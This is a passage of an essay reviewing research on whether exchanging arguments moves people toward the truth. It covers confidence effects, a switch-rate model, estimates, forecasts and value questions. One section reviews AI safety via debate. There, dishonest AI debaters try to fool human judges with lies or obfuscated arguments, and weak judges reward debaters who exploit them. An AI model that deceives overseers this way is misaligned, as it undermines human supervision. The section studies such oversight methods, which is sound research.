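In the experiment with complete and incomplete arguments, about a third of the people who read a complete argument accepted it and could explain it. If *t* is one third, the right answer would reach only about 14% of the population, and even if *t* is 0.9, only 53%. Hearing several arguments helps because at least one is then more likely to be correct. If each person heard three arguments and *t* were one third, the share would be about 30%.

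The simulation gives people only one chance to be convinced, however many correct arguments they hear. In a real conversation, people can raise an objection and hear the answer. This probably helps explain why a correct member convinced whole groups of Swiss students, whereas a single printed argument convinced fewer than half its readers.

### When confidence wins

On a third problem, ten-year-olds who had the right answer convinced their groups less often. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much has the collector made? The answer is €20, because the collector has paid €140 and received €160. The tempting answer is €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than it last sold for looks like a loss that cancels one of the two gains.

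In 13 groups, at least one child had found the right answer and justified it correctly, but only 8 of those groups adopted it. These were 7 of the 9 groups where the children with the right answer were more confident on average than the others, and 1 of the remaining 4. In this small sample, confidence predicted the outcome about as well as correctness did. Trouche and colleagues point out that Johnson and Torcivia got similar results with pairs of adults in 1967.

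Confidence can also prevail on easier problems. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, gave pairs of people several kinds of tasks, including easy mathematical problems. Trouche and colleagues report that on these problems, all 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. In some of those seven pairs, the other member may have been wrong too and had no correct argument to offer. But Zarnoth and Sniezek also found that confidence mattered beyond its link with accuracy, and that it predicted influence better on problems with provable answers than on matters of judgment. If people mainly weighed arguments, confidence should have predicted influence better on matters of judgment.

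Aramovich and Larson likewise concluded from group discussions of similar problems that "confidence was clearly the more important variable". When only one member had the right answer and was not very sure of it, that member tended not to speak up, so the others never heard the argument and could not judge it. Aramovich and Larson also found that correct members were more likely to demonstrate the solution when they were in the minority, and when the group's goal encouraged learning. So people explain their answers more when others need the explanation, but they first have to feel sure enough to speak.

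Trouche and colleagues reconcile these results with their own by arguing that the exceptions did not fully meet the conditions for a demonstrable problem. When people choose from a list of answers, some will be right by luck and unable to explain why. On other problems, participants lack the concepts needed to recognise the right answer. Neither explanation fits the stamp problem, which requires only addition and subtraction, and for which the children had correctly justified their answers. Trouche and colleagues suggest instead that these children could work out the right answer but not say what was wrong with the tempting one, and so found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

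Some evidence supports this explanation. In an earlier study by Sander and a colleague, 46% of undergraduates gave the tempting answer when the trader bought and sold the same object twice, but only 12% did so when there were two different objects. The repeated object does seem to mislead people, but this doesn't show that it stopped the children from persuading one another. Trouche and colleagues also proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and they had chosen these problems because arguments should matter most on them. They say the explanation needs testing. One test would be to teach some of the children who answer correctly a reply, such as asking the others to imagine that the collector buys a different stamp the second time. If the explanation is right, these children should persuade the others more often.

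The explanation does point to a real difference between the puzzles. Anyone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices and see the mistake. But a child given both sides of the stamp problem hears two neat calculations with different results, and the correct one doesn't show where the other goes wrong. When two arguments seem equally good, a listener has little to go on except how sure each speaker sounds.

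If so, arguments and confidence should both matter in ordinary discussions, which is what Tullis and Goldstone (2020) found in classrooms. Students answered 86 questions about their courses, discussed each with a partner and answered again. Those who had been right at first were more likely to keep their answers than those who had been wrong, and differences in confidence explained only part of this gap. Having everyone write down their reasons before the discussion could keep unsure people's arguments from going unheard, but it would not help listeners who can't tell which argument is better.

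## How large a truth advantage should a reflection procedure expect?

The experiments on arguments and confidence measured how often people change their minds in each direction, so we can use them to estimate how much more accurate a reflection procedure should make people's answers. The estimate also depends on several conditions that the argumentative theory does not supply.

### What the theory leaves open

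Good judges of arguments will reach the truth only if the better arguments support it. They always do in the bat and ball problem, where every argument for the wrong answer, 10 cents, contains a mistake. But when an unsafe drug happens to pass its trial, the better arguments support the false conclusion that it is safe.

Someone also has to make the better argument. *Natural born arguers*, an article on applying the argumentative theory to education, points out that people use little evidence when they argue, and suggests that they often don't have any available. For example, few people could cite from memory any evidence for their beliefs about why students fail at school. The best argument may therefore never come up in a discussion, even if it has been published.

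Listeners then have to follow the argument and accept its premises. *Natural born arguers* describes an experiment by Kahan and colleagues (2010) in which people read arguments for and against vaccination against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. The arguments relied heavily on statistics and had more influence when they came from someone who shared the reader's politics.

Finally, listeners have to be free and willing to change their minds. Making people answer to others for their decisions can improve their reasoning, because they look harder for good reasons. But it can also lead them to give up correct choices they fear they can't justify. A procedure that makes people defend their answers in public could have either effect.

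### A simple model

The model below shows how these conditions combine. It is a new illustration and does not come from any of the studies.

Let *x* be the share of people who have the right answer. In each round, a person who is wrong hears an argument for the truth with probability *a* and, having heard it, switches to the right answer with probability *p*. A person who is right hears an argument for a false answer with probability *b* and then switches to it with probability *q*. The share of right answers after the round is

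next *x* = *x*(1 − *bq*) + (1 − *x*)*ap*.

The first term counts the people who were right and stayed right, and the second counts those who were wrong and changed their minds. The share stops changing when equal numbers of people switch in each direction, so that *x* × *bq* = (1 − *x*) × *ap*. This happens at

*x* = *ap*/(*ap* + *bq*).

The settling point, expressed as odds, is (*a*/*b*) × (*p*/*q*), so it does not depend on how many people were right at the start. The ratio *p*/*q* is the size of the truth advantage, and it depends on how good the arguments are and how well listeners judge them. The ratio *a*/*b* depends on how often people hear each side. If people are reluctant to change their minds in either direction, *p* and *q* may fall by the same proportion, in which case the group reaches the same point more slowly.

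The switch rates in the table come from two sets of experiments by Trouche and colleagues. In one, people read other people's printed arguments, and in the other they judged their own arguments presented as someone else's.

| Source of the rates | *p* | *q* | How often people hear the false side | Share right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed arguments | 45% | 0% | As often as the true side | 100% |
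| Printed arguments, with a cautious *q* | 45% | 8.6% | As often as the true side | 84% |
| Own arguments in disguise | 59% | 34% | As often as the true side | 63% |
| Own arguments in disguise | 59% | 34% | Twice as often | 46% |

In the first case, nobody gives up the right answer, so everyone eventually reaches it. If everyone who is wrong hears an argument for the truth in each round, a group that starts with 12% right will have 52% right after one round and 96% after five.

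But the zero comes from only 35 cases. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 8.6%, which would lower the settling point to 84%. The 35 cases came from 23 students, so they were not fully independent, and the true rate could be somewhat higher. However, Trouche and colleagues also found no switches to the wrong answer in two online experiments that showed people a single opposing argument. Pooling the three experiments gives no switches in 74 cases, so *q* is probably at most about 4%. With the pooled *p* of 43%, the group would settle at 91% or higher, though it might settle lower if many of the right answers were lucky guesses.

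The third case is less encouraging. Here *p* and *q* are the rates at which people accepted their own disguised arguments for right and wrong answers. The truth still has an advantage, but more than a third of the group will be wrong at any given time. If people hear the false side more than about 1.7 times as often as the true one, most of the group ends up wrong.

Both rates in this case may be higher than they would be in ordinary use. The people who read an argument for the right answer had found that answer a few minutes earlier, so they were probably easier to convince of it than people who had been wrong. Similarly, those who read an argument for a wrong answer had already accepted it once. The two distortions move the settling point in opposite directions, and the experiment does not show which is larger.

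### When reconsidering lowers accuracy

Reflection improves a group's answers only if its first answers are less accurate than the settling point. If everyone hears an argument against their current answer, one round at the third case's rates would raise a group from 41% right to 62%. The same round would lower a group that started at 80% to 65%, because more of its members start with the right answer and could be persuaded by a plausible argument for the wrong one.

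An organiser who doesn't know the right answer can't tell these two groups apart by watching people change their minds. Even at the settling point of 63%, about a fifth of the group would give up the right answer in each round and about a fifth would adopt it, so many people would report that an argument had changed their minds even though the group was no more accurate than before.

The model also assumes, unrealistically, that each round brings a fresh argument as persuasive as the last and that people do not remember earlier rounds. Someone who has rejected a good argument once will probably reject it again, so people who are still wrong after several rounds will be harder to convince than the 45% rate implies. Someone who has understood a proof is unlikely to give it up later, so *q* should fall over time. The rates come from short puzzles, and nobody has shown that they apply to questions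 about policy or medicine.

Another simplification is that *a* and *b* stay fixed. That suits a procedure in which an organiser gives everyone an argument against their current answer. In a conversation, people hear an argument only if someone present makes it. Suppose each person hears one other member at random in each round, and everyone argues for what they currently believe. Then *a* equals *x* and *b* equals 1 − *x*, and the equation becomes

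next *x* = *x* + *x*(1 − *x*)(*p* − *q*).

In this version everyone eventually accepts the truth whenever *p* is greater than *q*, because fewer people make the false argument as fewer believe it. But progress is slow at first. At the rates in the third case, a group in which 12% are right would need nine rounds to pass 50%, whereas it would reach 60% in one round if an organiser made sure that everyone heard an opposing argument. The organiser would also keep the false argument in circulation after most people had stopped believing it, so the share who are right would never rise much above 63%. A sensible compromise might be to guarantee each side a hearing at the start and then let people talk freely.

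### What the theory predicts for different procedures

The argumentative theory predicts that people who reconsider alone, without hearing others' arguments, will mostly find more reasons for their first answer. Few will therefore change it, and those who do will not reliably move towards the truth. Trouche and colleagues found this when they had people justify their quick answers to syllogisms.

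A procedure can instead show everyone **one argument against their own answer**. The organiser does not need to know which answer is right, only to have an argument for each. The theory predicts a clear gain when the argument for the truth is hard to rebut, as in the marriage problem, and a smaller gain when it leaves room for objections. According to *Natural born arguers*, opponents of the death penalty who read that executed murderers cannot kill again may at first find the point strong. They then think of counter-arguments, and rate the argument as weak by the time an experimenter asks. If this is right, myside bias affects readers after their first evaluation, and with a written argument nobody is there to answer their objections. The account is hard to test, though, because experimenters usually see only the later rating.

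People who already have an opinion know the case for their own side, so showing them arguments on both sides should change their minds about as often as showing them only the opposing argument. Trouche and colleagues' results on the marriage problem fit this prediction. Of the people who had been wrong, 42% switched after reading both arguments, compared with 39% after reading only the opposing one. In an earlier study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, people also read one argument for each answer to several reasoning problems, and on most of the problems more people moved towards the answer experts consider correct than away from it. The experimenters wrote those arguments themselves, so they may have made a better case for the answer they believed in.

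**Group discussion** should do best, because a speaker can answer each objection as it comes up. *Natural born arguers* recommends groups of no more than four or five, since conversation breaks down in larger ones, with plenty of time and a ban on personal attacks. It adds that people who agree with one another, or are afraid to disagree, will not get these benefits. Results vary a lot even on logic puzzles. Members who were right nearly always prevailed in the Swiss groups but often did not in the online chats. The theory can attribute this difference to the lack of open disagreement in many of the chats, but it gave no number in advance.

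A **debate before a judge** separates the two tasks completely. Two advocates argue for opposing answers and a third person decides between them. The judge only has to evaluate other people's arguments, so the theory gives some reason to expect a good decision. But the advocates want to win, whereas Mercier expects the best results when everyone wants the right answer. A judge with no opinion of their own may also examine the arguments less critically than someone who disagrees with them. Researchers have studied this procedure most closely as a way of supervising AI systems.

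### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate a question before a human judge. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The aim is to get honest answers to questions that the judge could not answer alone. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

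A question about prime numbers shows why this might be true. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says there are 170. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 170, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob, the other debater, points to that half, and Alice has to divide it again. After about ten steps they are arguing about a single number. Alice can't win this debate by lying, because the judge can check whether that number is prime without counting all the primes below 1,000.

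More generally, Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle a very large class of problems called PSPACE. They describe this result as an analogy, because it assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, relaxed the second assumption. In the original framework, the honest debater might need exponentially many steps to defend the truth, which no real system could complete. In their new protocols, the honest debater needs far fewer steps and can still win against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many.

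Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, it sided with the honest one for 88.9% of the pictures. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them, so the judge had facts it could rely on.

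None of this depends on the argumentative theory. Irving and colleagues cite no work by Mercier or Sperber, and they call their central claim an empirical question. They worry that the claim could fail because of belief bias, since a judge may refuse to give up a false statement they already believe. To reduce this risk, they suggest using several judges, training them, or selecting people who are good at judging. They also say the debaters need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other could not refute.

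Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell developed the concern about judges in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They suggest that debate will help a good enough judge reach answers beyond their own ability, but that a weak or biased judge will reward debaters who exploit the weakness, and may do worse than without a debate. Irving and Askell did not know whether most people are above this threshold, or even whether there is a single threshold. In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert had not noticed. In a second debate, on quantum computing, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater.

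The amplifier idea resembles the settling point in the model, since in both the same procedure can make answers better or worse. The switch rates from the puzzles probably overstate the truth's advantage in debate, because the false arguments in those experiments came from ordinary people who believed them and had put little effort into them. A debater trained to win would search for the false argument that convinces the most judges, which would raise *q*. Training an opponent to expose that argument would lower *q*. The claim about lies amounts to a prediction that the opponent's effect is stronger.

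The evidence for a truth advantage is mixed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges did not become significantly more accurate in earlier experiments where debaters had only one or two turns each. It also discusses "obfuscated arguments", false arguments so long and complicated that an honest debater cannot locate the mistake. If these are common, a failure to refute an argument is only weak evidence that it is true.

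Debate seems to be better than relying on one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges who heard only this adviser were less accurate than judges who heard two opposing debaters. When people were advised by another person, many of their errors arose because the adviser hid the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength, but success in every game fell as the stronger system improved.

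*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers the most direct comparison with the argumentative theory. Human judges gave the right answer 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, so at least 28% of the answers that were wrong at first must have become right. Weaker AI models acting as judges did not improve in this way. The human judges' accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as a carry-over of their gains. But the reported *p*-value for that rise is 1.0, so it provides no real evidence of a carry-over.

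It may also be hard to train a debater to defend the truth. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a debater rewarded for convincing an AI judge of the true answer improved only slowly. The paper warns that the judge may find it harder to recognise sound reasoning on questions without a checkable answer. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what developers would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. One of their four main claims is that a system that does well in debate is mostly honest, and they identify research problems that must be solved before the overall case would be convincing. So the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to tell has some experimental support, but researchers have not established it for strong debaters or for questions that judges can't check.

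### Does a chatbot make solitary reflection better?

Solitary reflection might work better if something prompted people to question their own reasons. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police.

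Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes in one of three ways. Some talked to a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and not to push them to change their minds. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own. The rest watched an unrelated video.

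The main result was about the quality of the discussion, not the accuracy of anyone's judgment. Li and colleagues used a language model to score each message on an index whose criteria included justifying one's position, respecting counter-arguments and looking for agreement. About 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored above the median group that had watched the video. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement. The chatbot's benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start, and groups whose members were all on the same side showed no clear difference between conditions.

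Because the questions were much the same in both conditions, the comparison with writing suggests that the back-and-forth mattered, as the argumentative theory would predict. People who wrote alone also ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than those who watched the video. That fits the theory too, but the effect was small, and Li and colleagues did not adjust this exploratory result for the number of comparisons they made.

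The same language model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and rated the discussions, so it may have favoured ways of arguing that participants had picked up from it. Li and colleagues found good agreement when they checked the ratings against a second model and had people check 108 messages. But the second model was also from Google and may have had similar preferences.

The three policy questions have no agreed right answer, so a higher score on this index does not mean that a group was closer to the truth, and the study provides no values for *p* or *q*. The chatbot did affect when people changed their ratings of the policy. During the reflection stage, 30% of those who used it changed their rating, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, ratings in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount. To find out whether this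 kind of reflection makes people more accurate, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with questions whose answers they know.

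## Does the advantage hold when the answer cannot be demonstrated?

The model's switch rates come from puzzles whose answers anyone can check after hearing the right argument. Most questions that people want to think over cannot be checked this way. Someone deciding how to vote, how much to offer for a house or whether to report a colleague may have the better arguments but no proof to give a doubtful listener. Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for a demonstrable problem can fail in several ways, and the truth seems to keep more of its advantage when some conditions fail than when others do.

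### Provable answers with charged conclusions

A syllogism's validity depends only on its logical form, but people often judge it by their opinion of the conclusion. Massolo and Traversi tested whether discussion corrects this. In their first study, students judged factual syllogisms, half of which had believable conclusions, and answered alone before and after a group discussion. The second study, with 111 students, used the same logical forms, but the conclusions were for or against abortion, a subject of heated debate in Argentina, which legalised it in 2020. A conclusion counted as "welcome" if it agreed with the view of abortion the student had given in a questionnaire.

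The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| Type of syllogism | Factual, alone | Factual, in groups | Abortion, alone | Abortion, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable or welcome | 83% | 98% | 66% | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable or unwelcome | 63% | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| Invalid, believable or welcome | 51% | 44% | 62% | 75% |
| Invalid, unbelievable or unwelcome | 88% | 83% | 77% | 65% |
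| **All** | **71%** | **78%** | **67%** | **77%** |

On the factual syllogisms, all the improvement came from valid arguments. Students working alone often rejected a valid argument because its conclusion was false. Groups mostly avoided this mistake, and the students were still right 87% of the time when they later judged these arguments alone. Groups did no better on invalid arguments, and they scored slightly lower on those with believable conclusions, though that difference could be due to chance. Groups also called every type of argument valid more often than individuals did, by 20 percentage points for valid arguments and 6 for invalid ones. Discussion therefore improved the students' judgment, but it may also have made them slightly more willing to accept arguments in general.

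Three-quarters of the cases in which a group overruled a lone correct member involved an invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion. Everyone in the group believes such a conclusion, so nobody has much reason to look for a counterexample. Massolo and Traversi offer a similar explanation, and it fits Mercier's view that discussion helps when people disagree. But it also means discussion is least useful for correcting a mistake that everyone finds plausible.

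With the abortion syllogisms, groups became better at rejecting invalid arguments for welcome conclusions but worse at rejecting invalid arguments for unwelcome ones. The loss persisted when students answered alone again, and they got only 61% of the second kind right. Massolo and Traversi suggest that group members may have tried to win one another over to their position on abortion instead of finding the right answer, though they call this highly speculative. Their figures do not fit this explanation well, because 92% of the students supported abortion and 17 of the 25 groups had no opponent in them. If these groups had sided with their own opinion, they should have rejected more of the arguments against abortion, but they accepted more of them, both valid and invalid.

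With so few opponents, the study can hardly separate the effect of disliking a conclusion from the effect of the particular arguments against abortion it used, only two of which were invalid. Neither study had a comparison group that judged the same syllogisms twice without a discussion, so practice may account for some of the gains.

Massolo and Traversi also concluded that the truth-wins rule best described the groups on factual syllogisms and that majority rule best described them on abortion. But they counted matches differently in the two studies. For the factual syllogisms, they compared each rule with all 192 group answers, and truth wins matched 79%. For abortion, they used only the 153 correct group answers, and report that majority rule matched 48% and truth wins 21%. Yet in 148 of those 153 cases, at least one member had been right beforehand, which is all that truth wins requires.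 By the first study's method, truth wins would match at least 148 of the 200 answers about abortion, or 74%. The apparent change from truth wins to majority rule may therefore come mostly from the difference in counting.

There is also no good evidence that a lone correct member did worse when the subject was abortion. Such members prevailed in 7 of 17 cases (41%), compared with 27% on the factual syllogisms. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the 17 cases include groups that answered wrongly. The safer conclusion from both studies is that discussion helped people recognise valid arguments, even when they disliked the conclusions, but did not reliably help them spot invalid ones.

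### Missing concepts

Participants may also lack an idea they need to recognise the right answer. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, who had schoolchildren discuss several scientific problems. The children who were right often convinced their classmates on some problems, but on others the more confident children convinced their classmates of a wrong answer. On one physics problem, the children did worse after discussion than before.

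That problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which 13-year-olds had probably not learned. On a carousel, a horse near the edge has a greater ordinary speed than a horse near the centre because it travels further in the same time. The two horses have the same angular speed, the rate at which they turn around the centre, because they complete each turn together, so it can seem sensible to say that they move equally fast. A child who knows one meaning of "fast" can make a good case for the wrong answer, and a classmate who has guessed the right one may have no reply.

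Trouche and colleagues use this to defend the argumentative theory. They suggest that the children who were wrong may have understood the physics better than those who gave the right answer, and may have persuaded the others with sensible arguments, not just with confidence. People have defended false physical theories with very good reasons throughout history. They say that if no one in a group can properly understand a problem, the outcome does not show that people are bad at recognising good arguments.

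This is a fair defence of people's ability to judge arguments, but it considerably weakens the case for a truth advantage. It implies that competent listeners can move away from the truth because they judge well, when the best arguments available to them support a mistake. A teacher can see that this has happened on a school physics problem, but when nobody has yet answered the question, nobody can be sure that the group has the concepts it needs.

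The defence could also excuse almost any failure if defenders can decide afterwards that a concept was missing. A better test would teach some of the children the difference between the two kinds of speed, then have all of them discuss the problem. If the missing concept caused the failure, right answers should spread much more often among the children who had learned it.

Discussion can help children with scientific ideas they are able to understand. De la Hera, Sigman and Calero (2019), in *Social interaction and conceptual change pave the way away from children's misconceptions*, paired seven-year-olds who had different ideas about the Earth, such as its shape and where people live on it. Each pair had to agree on a drawing. In 15 pairs, the child who initially knew less improved from 0.53 to about 0.61 on an index of knowledge, while the child who initially knew more stayed close to 0.72.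 Twelve children who reviewed the material alone did not improve.

The gains came mostly from less knowledgeable children adopting their partners' answers. They may have been responding to good explanations, or just noticing who seemed to know more. Even so, the result contrasts with Levin and Druyan's, probably because one child in each pair already had a better picture of the Earth and could show it to the other.

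### Problems on which the experts disagree

The argument for a problem's standard answer sometimes fails to persuade people. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found this with problems about base rates (how common something is in general) when they had people read arguments for both the standard answer and a competing one.

In one of these, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. Of the cabs in the city, 85% are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue? The standard answer is 41%, though many people say 80%. Out of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness calls blue are blue.

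Hearing this kind of argument led few people to adopt the standard answer. Those who relied on the witness scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who gave the standard answer.

Trouche and colleagues reply that experts have argued over such problems for decades, so it is no surprise that untrained people don't find one side clearly more convincing. Some critics, for example, say that the share of green cabs in a city is a poor guide to a particular accident, since it doesn't show which company's cabs were on that road or how carefully they drive. But if specialists have failed to settle these problems, people can't be expected to settle them in a brief exchange of arguments, and many of the questions that people most want a reflection procedure to answer are of this sort.

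Stanovich and West also used their results in the opposite direction, to infer which answer is right from which answer people moved toward after hearing both arguments. This inference relies on a suggestion by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky that people who understand a correct principle better will be more willing to accept it.

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether arguments would change people's choices in a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In a well-known version, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second. This combination violates standard decision theory, because taking away an 89% chance of $1 million from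 both options in the first choice produces the second. When Slovic and Tversky presented arguments for and against the standard theory, people found the case against it at least as convincing as the case for it and tended not to change their choices.

The result might mean that the standard principle is wrong, or that people failed to appreciate a good argument for it. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, doubts that such evidence can decide between rival principles of rationality, and notes little sign that anyone has used it successfully. This evidence also cannot be used to test the truth advantage, because anyone who identifies the right answer by seeing which way people move has already assumed that arguments favour the truth.

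### Estimates

Questions about quantities have right answers that researchers can look up, even if participants can't prove them to one another. Gains on such questions were modest at the French science festival, but a bigger experiment found larger gains.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 people in an auditorium in Buenos Aires. Each person first answered eight questions alone, including the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds per question. Groups of five then had a minute each to agree on answers to four of the questions, and finally everyone answered all eight again alone.

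After discussion, people's own estimates had 31% less error on average. The mean of only four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the mean of 1,400 people's first estimates. On questions people had not discussed, averaging their second estimates reduced the error by less than 3%.

The main analysis covers only 280 of the 946 groups, because the other groups' answers were incomplete, and these 280 may have been unusually attentive. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with 100 students in a laboratory, the average of four groups' answers was again more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's first estimates.

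Confidence does not explain these results well. Navajas and colleagues calculated what each group would have answered under seven simple rules, such as adopting the most confident member's estimate or taking the median. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. When the laboratory students rated descriptions of what they had done, "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored highest, at 7.7 out of 10. Following whoever sounded most confident scored a little over 6, so by their own account confidence mattered too. People may also describe their discussions as more reasonable than they were.

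Keeping the groups separate was important because, after discussion, estimates within each group moved closer together while the groups' averages moved further apart, so one group's overestimate could cancel another's underestimate. The average of five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first estimates. For a reflection procedure that collects estimates, this favours many small, separate discussions over one large one.

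Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, looked at what people say in such discussions. They had 500 people answer similar questions in online chats of four. On their scale, the mean of a group's first estimates had an average error of 1.18, while the answer the group agreed on had an average error of 0.72. The more accurate and more confident members did not dominate the chats, as each of the four sent about a quarter of the messages.

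Trained raters then judged how much each group had combined its members' numbers and how much it had broken the question into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, a group might compare it to a building of 100 storeys and allow 3.5 metres for each, which gives 350 metres. Groups that broke the question down more were more accurate, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.20 with error). In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 60 groups either to break the question down or to share and combine their estimates. The groups that broke it down made modestly smaller errors.

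These findings suggest how arguments can help without a proof. Nobody in the group can demonstrate the height of the tower, but most people can tell whether 3.5 metres is reasonable for a storey or whether the multiplication is right. Breaking the estimate into steps gives the group several questions it can partly check instead of one it can't. A listener who knows nothing about the Eiffel Tower can still improve the answer by objecting to one of the steps.

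A third study compared 80 people using this method in groups with 80 using it alone, and those in groups improved more. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues take this as evidence for reasoning together, but people in groups also heard what three others knew and guessed, which would help even if nobody judged an argument well. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of shared information, they would have needed to show some of the people working alone what three others had written.

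### Forecasts

When people make a forecast, nobody can look up the answer yet, and even a well-reasoned forecast can turn out badly by chance. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and that a discussion moves a forecaster from 50% to 70%. Researchers often score forecasts by the squared difference from the outcome, which they count as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. The forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of

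0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and discussion raises a group's forecast to 70% from something lower. The discussion has improved the forecast, but three times in ten the event won't happen, and the discussion will seem to have made the forecast worse. Researchers therefore need many questions to find out whether arguments make forecasters more accurate.

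Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) studied forecasters in a two-year tournament on geopolitical events. They randomly assigned some to work alone and others to work in teams, which could share information and discuss the reasons for their forecasts. The teams were more accurate. Training in probability and grouping the best forecasters together also improved accuracy. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cite later work in which small groups gave better answers than individuals and crowds, including Dezecache and colleagues' 2022 study of forecasts.

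Such results count against a strict version of a view that Navajas and colleagues attribute to Hélène Landemore and Scott Page, that people should pool their numbers when making predictions and exchange reasons only when solving problems. But these results are less direct evidence for the argumentative theory than the experiments with printed arguments, because members of a forecasting team can also pass on news, remind one another to update old forecasts and work harder because others are watching. The team's advantage includes all of these effects, and does not give separate values for *p* and *q*, the rates at which people switch to better and worse answers.

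### Questions of value

Researchers can check whether discussion improved people's estimates and forecasts because they eventually learn the answer, but they have no such check for ethical questions. Massolo and Traversi draw on the psychologist Robert Abelson's distinction between "testable" beliefs, which evidence can confirm or refute, and "distal" beliefs, such as values and ideologies, which it can't. Their own experiment on abortion measured only whether students could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. No experiment of that kind could measure whether discussion improved anyone's view of abortion.

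Suppose that 100 people support legalising assisted dying and 100 oppose it. After each person hears the best argument for the other side, 30 opponents and 10 supporters change their minds. This is a threefold advantage for truth if legalisation is right, and for falsehood if it is wrong. *p* and *q* have no meaning until somebody knows which answer is true, so the experiment can show only that the arguments for legalisation persuaded more of these people.

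They might have done so for reasons unrelated to the truth. The supporters may have already heard the opposing argument many times, while the opponents were hearing the supporting argument for the first time. One position may also be easier to defend in front of others. Mercier writes that people reasoning alone sometimes choose the option they could most easily justify, which may not be the best one. And people who disagree about values may not want the same outcome, so they may lack the common goal that he thinks a productive argument requires.

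When an answer cannot be demonstrated, agreement does not establish that it is right. People who began with different views may come to agree because they found the right answer, or because they share a prejudice that none of them was inclined to question. The students who accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions also agreed with one another.

A more promising approach is to test a procedure on questions with known answers and then trust it on ethical ones. How much to trust it depends on whether people make mistakes for the same reasons in both. Groups improve their estimates largely because their members know different things. An ethical mistake may come from self-interest or from indifference to people outside the group, and more facts will not necessarily correct it. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general knowledge, where a group can easily judge whether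 its choice is correct, and to people who have no reason to vote strategically.

Many ethical disputes contain factual questions, and a procedure may improve people's answers to those. In Guess and Coppock's experiment on capital punishment, the evidence changed people's beliefs about deterrence more than their support for the death penalty. People who think that the state should never kill, or that murderers deserve to die, can change their minds about deterrence without changing their position on the death penalty.

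Some philosophers hold that a moral judgment is right if people would accept it after full and informed reflection. On that view, ideal reflection would reach the right answer by definition, but real reflection, with limited time and information, might not. Researchers who watched people change their minds still could not tell whether the new views were closer to the ones those people would hold after ideal reflection.

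## When does exchanging arguments leave people further from the truth?

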